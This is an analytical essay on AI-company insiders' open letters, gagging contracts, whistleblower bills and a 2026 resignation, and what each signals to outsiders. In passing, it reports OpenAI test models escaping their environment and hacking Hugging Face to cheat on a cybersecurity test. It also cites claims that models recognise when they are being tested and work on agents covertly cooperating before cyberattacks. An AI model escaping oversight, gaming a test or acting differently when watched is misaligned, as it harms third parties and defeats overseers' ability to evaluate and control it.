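The website showed 1,134 signers on the first evening and 1,171 soon afterwards, and the programmer Simon Willison quoted a total of 1,324 a few days later. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first evening, when it included 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

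The SDI pledge had shown that a list of names means much more when outsiders know how many people could have signed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints Andrew Trask's estimates, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. The combined share was 4%, compared with the 57% of faculty at leading physics departments who refused SDI money. But the LinkedIn totals presumably include salespeople and office staff, and the statement was only hours old at the time. Mowshowitz points out that far more than 4% of the best-known researchers signed.

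### What it cost to sign with the boss

In 2024, AI company employees wrote an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Company leaders themselves signed the July 2026 statement, including Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta's chief scientist for AI, and senior managers at Google DeepMind. Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) adds that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

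An engineer who signs beside the chief executive risks very little and may feel some pressure to sign, so each signature is weaker evidence of personal alarm. In the earlier hypothetical example, a signature that carried no risk had a likelihood ratio of 1.4. If unworried people also sign because the chief executive did, and this raises the chance that an insider signs when AI risk is low from 35% to 45%, the ratio falls to about 1.1.

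Of the first 1,134 signers, 267 chose to stay anonymous, so some people evidently saw a risk in signing. The anonymous signers could not have been seeking public credit, but outsiders cannot check who they were or what they knew.

The leaders' signatures make the statement harder to dismiss. Critics can attribute an employee's protest to a grievance or a chief executive's warning to public relations, but those explanations are less convincing when both sign the same text, and when people at competing companies sign it too. A commercial motive remains possible, since a jointly agreed pace could also protect today's leading companies from newcomers.

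### Schulman's reason for signing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. A worry that a thousand people hold privately is not common knowledge, because each may think the others don't share it.

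Suppose that three companies would each slow down if the other two did, but each believes the others are determined to race. None of them proposes a slowdown, although all three want one. A public list of signers from all three companies changes what each expects of the others. Expectations play the same role in Lohmann's small model of protest. The signers don't need to sacrifice anything for the list to have this effect, provided they really want a joint slowdown.

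A company that intends to keep racing also has a reason to sign, because it would like its rivals to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this harder situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever its rivals do, even if they all know that everyone would prefer a joint slowdown. The companies would also need ways to check on one another and enforce a deal, which the signers asked for. Schulman hoped the labs would start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

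### How much the signers agreed on

The signers' personal comments show differences in how they understood the text that an outsider could not see from their names alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow it. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

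Mowshowitz thinks the statement shows unmistakably that many employees expect automated research to speed up soon and are "terrified" of what may follow. The text supports the first claim fairly well, but "terrified" describes Gao better than Sawyer.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused the signers of "softpedaling". They had opened by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this was not guaranteed. He imagined engineers writing that way about a bridge that some experts thought more likely than not to collapse. Mowshowitz agreed that the sentence was too gentle, but thought the organisers had said about as much as they could without losing important signers.

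Some comments were more informative than the statement. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big gains in training were easier to find and now half wished they were harder. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, wanted more openness about how companies train frontier models and use them internally, a demand that would apply to his own employer.

### What followed

The statement changed the minds of at least some specialists. Daniel Kokotajlo, who publishes probabilistic forecasts of AI development, became substantially more optimistic that people would choose wisely, and attributed the change largely to that day's news.

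An effect on government is harder to find. Altman said in a podcast on the day of publication that companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development", but he was talking about the escaped models. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in August but did not publish it. The signers had said their request built on work already under way to monitor new models, so the framework may well have come about without them.

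### The November 2026 statement about Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. According to its signers, Anthropic warns that AI capable of improving itself could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it, and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company."

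According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), CAIS cited Anthropic's pitch to investors that self-improving AI was a core advantage, and its decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. These charges concern public conduct, so readers could check them without relying on the signers.

The signers included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians and several campaigners for a halt to AI development. Another signer, Guillaume Verdon, founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Dellinger reports that Verdon objects to Anthropic because it might lock its competitors into safety rules. Soares, who thinks AI could destroy humanity, also signed.

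Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, considered it a strength that the signers "disagree on almost everything". Their agreement makes it unlikely that the list came from a single faction's grudge. But Verdon would presumably have signed whether or not Anthropic's models were dangerous, so his signature is not evidence either way. Readers can infer that both men distrust Anthropic with power, but they can't count the signatures as support for more safety regulation or for less.

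Signing was harder for some people than for a tenured mathematician. Hendrycks wrote that numerous AI safety groups had privately agreed with the statement but could not sign "without risking relationships or future funding". Nobody can check how many there were, and Hendrycks had an interest in making support look wider. If the claim is right, the people who held back knew Anthropic well, and their signatures would have carried more weight. Nathan Lambert, an advocate of openly released models, had a different reason for not signing. He thinks Anthropic is seeking power but found the wording too strong.

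Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion the next day, in the largest share offering on record. The statement had over 1,000 signers by 24 November.

### Signatures compared with refusals

More people can sign a statement in a day than have ever resigned from AI companies in protest, and they all endorse the same text. A resignation may come with a letter that mixes several complaints, or with no explanation. But a statement's organisers choose wording that many people can accept, so even a clear statement may not show what each signer believes.

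Many signatures can make up for how little each signer risks, up to a point. With the hypothetical figures above, five independent signatures with a ratio of 1.4 are slightly stronger evidence than one resignation with a ratio of 5. If the boss's endorsement has cut the ratio for each signature to 1.1, it takes seventeen signatures to match the resignation. But signatures on one statement are far from independent, because colleagues have seen the same evidence and each other's names.

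Jacob Coxon was one of the 533 Anthropic employees on the first evening's list, where hardly anyone would have noticed him. Public attention to AI risk surged only when he resigned that September.

### Signing and staying

Many critics doubt people who warn that a technology could kill everybody and then go back to building it, arguing that they would stop if they meant it. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (2026) makes a similar criticism of company leaders, who say that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. He is unsure whether that justifies building the technology, but he is sure it obliges them to do everything in their power to change the circumstances, and he does not think they are doing so.

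One reply is that a worried person may stay because they think it lowers the risk, as a safety researcher might if they expected a less careful replacement. This position is coherent, but it is also convenient for someone with a large salary, and an unworried colleague would stay too. Staying therefore doesn't prove that signers are insincere, but their explanation for it is only weak evidence of sincerity.

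"Pacing the Frontier" allows a better reply to the charge of hypocrisy. Its signers said that no company could usefully slow down alone, and they asked for rules that would apply to every company. People who vote for a higher tax are not hypocrites for declining to pay extra before it passes. Signing also carried some financial risk, because the rules might reduce the value of the signers' own shares, but the expected loss was small if few of them thought the government would act soon.

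Anonymous surveys help check whether signers were sincere, because respondents gain no publicity and need not please an employer. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least 10%. Many researchers therefore take the risk seriously even when answering anonymously, which makes it less likely that the signers were insincere.

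The survey has weaknesses. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. The answers also depended on wording, a problem with surveys that Lohmann had warned about. The median rose to 10% when the question was specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by a failure to control AI, even though that is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Most respondents did not work at the companies whose staff signed in July 2026, and AI had changed a lot by then. A random, anonymous poll of those companies' employees, like the one the Hart firm ran among physicists in the Star Wars dispute, would be a much better test of the signers.

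Even a perfect poll would measure only what the staff believe. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport responds to Anthropic employees who said publicly that the AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. He can accept that they are sincere and still disagree, because he thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can create superintelligence. To answer him, the signers would have to show outsiders the evidence that frightened them.

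## The right to warn letter, 2024

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing his when he left in April and refused to sign the exit agreement. On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for the freedom to warn the public about risks, but signing it did not involve refusing any work.

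### The terms for leaving OpenAI

Kokotajlo, the forecaster who was later encouraged by "Pacing the Frontier", was one of several people who left OpenAI over a few months. William Saunders, a research engineer, left in February. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike left in May. They had led the "superalignment" team, which worked on managing the risks of powerful models. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products", according to a New York Times story that the NZ Herald republished.

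Most of their colleagues had shown different priorities. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of the staff threatened to quit unless he came back, and he was reinstated within days. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) points out that the company's commercial prospects could make employees' equity worth millions of dollars.

The same equity helped to keep departing staff quiet. On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked them to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company. In the passage Willison quotes, Piper wrote that the ban lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned.

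Piper soon published more from leaked company documents. According to a separation letter, departing employees had to sign within 60 days to keep their shares. In a message that Hasnain quotes from Vox, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the provision dated from 2019.

### What Kokotajlo stood to lose

Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". By his account, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. When he quit, he emailed his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly".

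He was prepared to give up all his vested equity, which was worth roughly $1.7 million and, he said, made up the vast majority of his net worth. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the sum at nearly $2 million.

Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement is closer to Spence's signalling model than most refusals are. Two people leaving with the same shares would lose the same amount by not signing, but they might not value the freedom to criticise the company equally. Someone with no complaint about OpenAI could promise never to criticise it and lose almost nothing, so only a person who expected to want to criticise it would give up $1.7 million to keep that freedom. The amount was also unusually easy for outsiders to see once he had told reporters about it.

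His sincerity is therefore hard to doubt, but his judgement is easier to question. He told The New York Times that he saw a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, and someone who believes that may care less about savings than other people do. He had also worked at an AI safety organisation before OpenAI, so he was more likely than most employees to resign over risk, whatever he found there. But he had become more worried since then. In the earlier job he had predicted that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything a human can) might arrive in 2050, and by 2024 he saw a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2027. Part of that change came from progress that anyone could see, so an outsider cannot tell how much came from inside knowledge.

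### OpenAI's reversal

Altman responded to Piper's first article within days. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his post, which said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that he was "genuinely embarrassed" by the provision and had not known about it. Gizmodo reported that the leaked documents suggested he had known, because he and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk.

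The company promised to remove the clauses from its standard paperwork and to release former employees from them, so Kokotajlo apparently never suffered the loss he had accepted. That does not weaken the signal, because in April he could not have known that OpenAI would back down.

This all happened before the open letter, so the letter cannot have caused it. Piper's reporting was the main cause, and Kokotajlo helped her by explaining on the record why he had quit. Anyone who had signed the agreement would have risked their shares by doing the same.

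It took longer to establish which former OpenAI staff were free to talk. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* describes how companies signal that they have received a secret demand for customers' data when the law forbids them to reveal it. A company states on its website that it has never received such a demand, then deletes the statement if one arrives. Former OpenAI staff could similarly announce that they were under no obligation to stay quiet. When the post appeared, few had publicly confirmed their release, so outsiders could not tell whether the others were free to talk.

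### What the letter asked for

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* called on AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate against critics by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
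3. They would support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise concerns with those same bodies and with the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against employees who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The signers limited their fourth and boldest demand. They accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it before going to the public. Until then, they wanted people to stay free to speak publicly.

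Eleven of the thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name: Saunders, Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The other six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Kokotajlo said they feared retaliation. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

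The named signers took some risk, but by June OpenAI had already promised not to cancel vested equity, which removed the largest known penalty for a former employee. The anonymous signers showed how current staff felt about speaking openly, but readers could not check who they were.

### Why it revealed little about the danger

The signers listed risks ranging from entrenched inequality and misinformation to losing control of AI systems and human extinction, and pointed out that AI companies, governments and other experts had already acknowledged them. They also said, without giving examples, that the companies held a great deal of non-public information about what their systems could do and how well their safeguards worked.

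On the day the letter came out, Platformer complained that people who sign such letters fail to connect their fears to particular products and decisions, though it acknowledged that the signers' contracts might be the reason. It said readers would see in the letter whatever they already believed about AI safety, which is roughly what one should expect from weak evidence. It preferred a 165-page paper published the same day by Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired in April for leaking. The paper detailed a possible path from GPT-4 to superintelligence.

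Kokotajlo made one specific allegation, in an interview rather than in the letter. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, then unreleased. He had heard that Microsoft did this without approval from the joint safety board that was supposed to review new models. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. Microsoft later reversed that denial after press scrutiny, as Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan noted in a letter to Altman that August (Warren and Trahan, 2024). Nobody has shown that the tests did serious harm, but they gave outsiders a rare chance to check an insider's account against a company's denial, and Kokotajlo's account proved more accurate.

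### What silence had been worth

Outsiders learned much more from the letter and the Vox articles about the people who had said nothing. Suppose again that an outsider puts the chance that a project is high-risk at 20%, and that a former employee who is free to talk will publicly criticise the company with probability 30% if the risk is high and 5% if it is low. If ten former employees all keep quiet, and the outsider counts each one's silence as separate evidence, the estimate drops to about 1%.

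Now suppose a contract makes all of them ten times less likely to speak, so that the probabilities are 3% and 0.5%. Ten silent leavers then lower the estimate only to about 16%. An outsider who was reassured by the silence and then learned about the contracts should raise their estimate from 1% back to 16%, even without learning anything new about AI.

OpenAI's terms were especially misleading because the agreement was secret. Outsiders can discount people's silence when they know those people are barred from speaking, as lawyers and intelligence officers are. Before May 2024, they had no reason to discount the silence of former OpenAI employees. Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos likewise had no reason to discount his silence.

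The existence of the contracts is weaker evidence that the technology is dangerous. A company with dangerous secrets has more reason to pay for silence, but so does any company that dislikes bad publicity. OpenAI had also introduced the provision three years before it released ChatGPT.

### Regulators and senators take up the contracts

Lawmakers and whistleblowers focused on the restrictions on what employees could say. In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets and forbids companies to obstruct people who want to report to it. A letter to the SEC's chair on 1 July alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required the company's consent before staff could give confidential information to federal authorities, and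 made employees waive the payments Congress offers whistleblowers.

The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* first reported the whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC on 13 July. Their lawyer said the SEC had responded, but the newspaper could not determine whether it had opened an investigation. The complaint came in the same month as the open letter and drew on the same grievance. But it relied on the text of the contracts, which Vox had already exposed, so the whistleblowers could have filed it without the open letter.

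Five senators wrote to Altman on 22 July, and Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, wrote on 1 August. Grassley (2024) cited the open letter by name, along with the SEC complaint and two Washington Post articles. He asked whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, how many employees had asked for permission to talk to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. He did not ask how dangerous its models were. He also wrote that he had been objecting to restrictive non-disclosure agreements for over a decade.

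Warren and Trahan cited the open letter a week later but mistakenly attributed to it a line from Kokotajlo's resignation email about losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. The mistake suggests that they remembered his reason for leaving rather than the thirteen signers' demands. Warren and Trahan did ask about things the signers would have wanted to know, such as how many reports OpenAI's anonymous hotline had received and how many had reached the board.

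On 17 September 2024 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Saunders and from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who had voted to remove Altman. Saunders testified that for long periods OpenAI's security had gaps that would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. The letter had not included private information of this kind. It had made Saunders better known as a witness, and the dispute over the contracts had given senators a reason to seek testimony.

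### From SB 1047 to the federal bill

Three American bills would have given legal force to part of what the signers wanted. The table compares whom each bill protects and what those people may report.

| Bill | Who could report | What they could report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Employees and contractors | Breaches of the bill, or an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm | Vetoed in September 2024 |
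| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for handling safety risks | Breaches of the law, or dangers that could kill or injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage | Law since September 2025 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, or a "substantial and specific" danger to the public | In committee since May 2025 |

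State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the bill already included protections for whistleblowers when the California Senate passed it two weeks before the open letter. It would mainly have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. In August Kokotajlo and Saunders criticised OpenAI for opposing it, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by the risks of their uses.

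In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which started from the whistleblower section of the vetoed bill, and Newsom signed it that September. It also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns, similar to part of the letter's second demand. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law protects. An engineer outside the safety teams who discovers a problem may not be covered. Because the provisions come from a bill that predates the letter, the letter can have played only a supporting role in them.

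The events of 2024 had more influence on the federal bill. Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The announcement from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), justified the bill by the chilling effect of AI companies' severance and non-disclosure agreements, which Vox had exposed and the signers had complained about. The bill also addresses the signers' argument that ordinary whistleblower protections were no use to them because those laws focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. Under the bill, an employee would not have to show that anyone had broken the law.

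Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with the 2026 escape from OpenAI's test environment. An employee who had foreseen the escape and told the government might have had no protection, because it is unclear what law the company would have been breaking. But federal law had used the phrase "substantial and specific" danger for decades to protect government employees, and Grassley could have borrowed it without prompting from OpenAI's staff.

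The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an unofficial tracker's page, showed no action in the following year, although 22 groups had urged the committee's chairman to support it. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. In mid-October *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the version that the House had passed with one from a Senate committee, so the final text was not settled.

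By then, other bills had taken much of the attention. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals on frontier AI in Congress, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. One is by Trahan, who had written to Altman with Warren in 2024. Her earlier draft with Representative Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), but her revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place.

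None of the three whistleblower bills would protect an employee who went to a newspaper. The federal bill covers warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or the employee's own managers, and the Californian bills cover reports to officials or within the company. Officials would learn more under these laws than they could from a resignation, and probably sooner. The public might still learn nothing, although the letter's signers had asked for the right to warn it directly.

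### What the companies changed

OpenAI told senators on 31 July 2024 that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees, and that its handbook now allowed staff to report to any government agency. It had opened its anonymous hotline in March, before Piper's articles and the letter. In July Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that his company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements. He said the company had never tied them to vested equity, had begun removing them in June, and would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

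These changes met most of the letter's first demand and made it easier for people who left later to speak, including the 2024 group, some of whom went on to do research and forecasting in public. Kokotajlo's refusal and the leak to Vox were the main causes of the changes. The letter probably helped hold the companies to their promises, because it kept the subject in the news and gave senators a document to cite.

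It is harder to know whether people who still work at these companies feel safe to object. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch she thought risky and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the accusation. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and presumably most colleagues deciding whether to raise their own concerns cannot either.

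## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He published his reasons himself, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo's reasons for leaving OpenAI in 2024 reached the public mainly through journalists. Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage when a model learns from a vast body of text. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he was leaving the industry altogether. Two days after the announcement, his post had over 150 million views (Forlini, 2026).

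### What he argued

Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Self-improving here means that an AI system does the research that produces a more capable successor. In TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Coxon said he made his decision after concluding that progress was speeding up and that nobody had it under control, not because of any single breakthrough.

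Coxon's evidence for the speed of AI progress came from mathematics, which he had studied at Cambridge. OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, after running about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours. He feared what would happen when AI sped up AI research in the same way. On control, he cited the July escape of OpenAI's test models, which had hacked the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. He also told Axios that models now recognise when people are testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

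According to The Next Web, Coxon thought the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, and that private companies should not decide by themselves whether to develop such systems. He did not accuse either company of faking that work. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected any company under that pressure to cut corners eventually. His claim that neither company was acting responsibly is hard to reconcile with this unless he thought joining the race was itself irresponsible, which seems to be what he meant.

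Before leaving, Coxon talked to many colleagues and found broad agreement that the industry's course was dangerous. He told TIME that they kept working because of "this atmosphere of almost resignation" about the race, even if they saw a decent chance of everything spiralling out of control. He also thought excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead.

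He was harsher about OpenAI, where he said many more people were working just for the money or had not thought about the stakes. He said people at Anthropic debated the risks openly, while frequent leaks at OpenAI made candid discussion difficult. These are his personal impressions, and he had spent only four months at Anthropic.

Forlini complained that Coxon left the public alarmed without saying what anyone should do. Coxon was a little more specific in the TIME interview. At a minimum, he wanted the leading companies to agree not to speed up self-improvement by relying on their powerful internal models to develop the next ones. But that is a demand on companies, and it gives legislators little to put in a bill.

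### Why so many people read it

More senior people had given similar warnings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares their view counts. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril", drew about 1 million in two days. One person can account for several views, but a gap this large still needs an explanation.

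Coxon's job may be part of the explanation. TIME points out that many of the most prominent researchers who had left with public warnings worked on safety, and people often choose safety work because they are already worried. Coxon had helped build the capabilities he now feared, so outsiders had less reason to think he had joined Anthropic intending to object. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, adds that the announcement was his first post on X and that he had never spoken publicly about his fears. That is nearly right, although his name was on the July staff statement among hundreds of others.

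His resignation also had a visible financial cost. Anthropic's staff must work there for six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he says in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The remark counters the common suspicion that AI researchers exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. Someone who merely disliked the job would have had good reason to wait two more months, especially since Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Axios did not report the value of the shares he forfeited. He also criticised OpenAI, although he still owned shares in it.

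The post already had over 115 million views when Axios reported that Coxon had given up the shares, so giving them up can't explain why the post spread so widely. The sacrifice probably made people who had already read the warning take it more seriously.

Lichtenberg puts more weight on timing. When Sharma resigned, public opinion was only beginning to turn against data centres, but by September most Americans opposed building them rapidly. In one survey, 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Many of these people would have welcomed an insider's attack on AI companies, whatever they thought about extinction.

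He also describes what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and something as trivial as which accounts happen to share a post first can start it. The number of views is therefore no evidence of whether Coxon was right.

Sharma's case is the closest comparison, because he left the same company seven months earlier with a similar message. The Hugging Face break-in, the July statement and the change in opinion on data centres all came between the two resignations. Coxon also had a different job, and his colleagues publicly backed him. With only two cases, nobody can tell how much each of these differences contributed, or how much was luck.

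### Confirmation from people who stayed

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The day after Coxon resigned, Hubinger wrote on X that Coxon was correct and that people at the company did believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that they were not clearly on track to have one.

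Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, agreed that extinction was possible within a few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, then still at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Hirschman observed that exit tends to weaken voice, but in September 2026 Coxon's resignation prompted people still at Anthropic to speak, and what they said made his resignation more credible. A sceptic could suppose that Coxon had misjudged his colleagues or wanted attention, but Hubinger knew what Anthropic's safety researchers believed and had no obvious reason to exaggerate his own team's lack of a plan. Far fewer people would probably have seen Hubinger's estimate if Coxon's resignation had not been in the news that week. Newport, who doubts that the companies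 can build superintelligence at all, found the replies more shocking than the resignation.

A hypothetical example shows how much a colleague's confirmation can add to a claim made by someone who resigns in protest. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 40% chance that many of a company's staff privately fear extinction. The person resigning has an 80% chance of claiming this if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false, since angry people exaggerate. Hearing the claim raises the outsider's estimate to 57%. Suppose also that a senior colleague who has kept their job has a 10% chance of publicly confirming the claim if it is true and a 0.5% chance if it is false. A confirmation raises the estimate to 96%. Silence lowers it only to 55%, because most people in that position would say nothing either way.

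The calculation concerns what the staff believe. The replies add much less to the case that the staff are right, because Hubinger, Marks and Coxon worked for one company and had presumably seen much of the same evidence. The Next Web cautions that Hubinger gave a personal estimate, and that many serious researchers put the probability far lower, some at effectively zero.

Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the staff's beliefs, but he didn't agree that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly. Many readers may have assumed he endorsed both claims.

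This kind of confirmation depends on the employer. If Anthropic was as open to debate as Coxon described, Hubinger risked less by replying than someone at a more guarded company would have. Someone who resigned from a more guarded company might get no public support even if most colleagues agreed, and outsiders could wrongly conclude that none did.

### Whether opinion moved

To measure the resignation's effect on the public, the best polls are those that asked the same question before and after it.

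| Question | Earlier answers | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos: is AI having a negative impact on society? | 36% in August 2026 | 39% |
| Quinnipiac: will AI do more harm than good in your day-to-day life? | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% |

The Reuters/Ipsos question comes closest to isolating the effect of the resignation. The Hugging Face break-in and the July statement both came before the August poll, so neither can easily explain a rise after it. The September poll questioned 1,277 adults over the four days ending on 20 September, with a margin of error of three points (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). The 39% was the highest share since the question was first asked in March.

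But if the August sample was about the same size, chance alone would produce a gap of three points or more in about one comparison in eight. Even if the rise was real, Coxon's resignation may not explain it, because the companies' leaders were also calling for a slowdown that month and 69% of respondents said they had followed that story.

Quinnipiac's figures suggest that concern about AI was growing well before the resignation. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points in the year to March. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that share little changed. The escaped agents, the staff statement and Coxon's post all came in the six months between those polls, and together they did not push the figure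 up. Semafor reports that in a Bentley University and Gallup survey from before September, nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

These questions are an imperfect test because they ask about harm in general, and Coxon was warning about extinction. A person could become much more afraid of extinction and give the same answer about daily life. YouGov (2023) asked about extinction directly in November 2023 and found that 43% of 1,989 adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern has since risen from 42% to 61% among liberals, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. The two readings are nearly three years apart, so the rise could have happened at any time between them, and a post that reached so many people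 would be an odd explanation for a rise among liberals but not conservatives.

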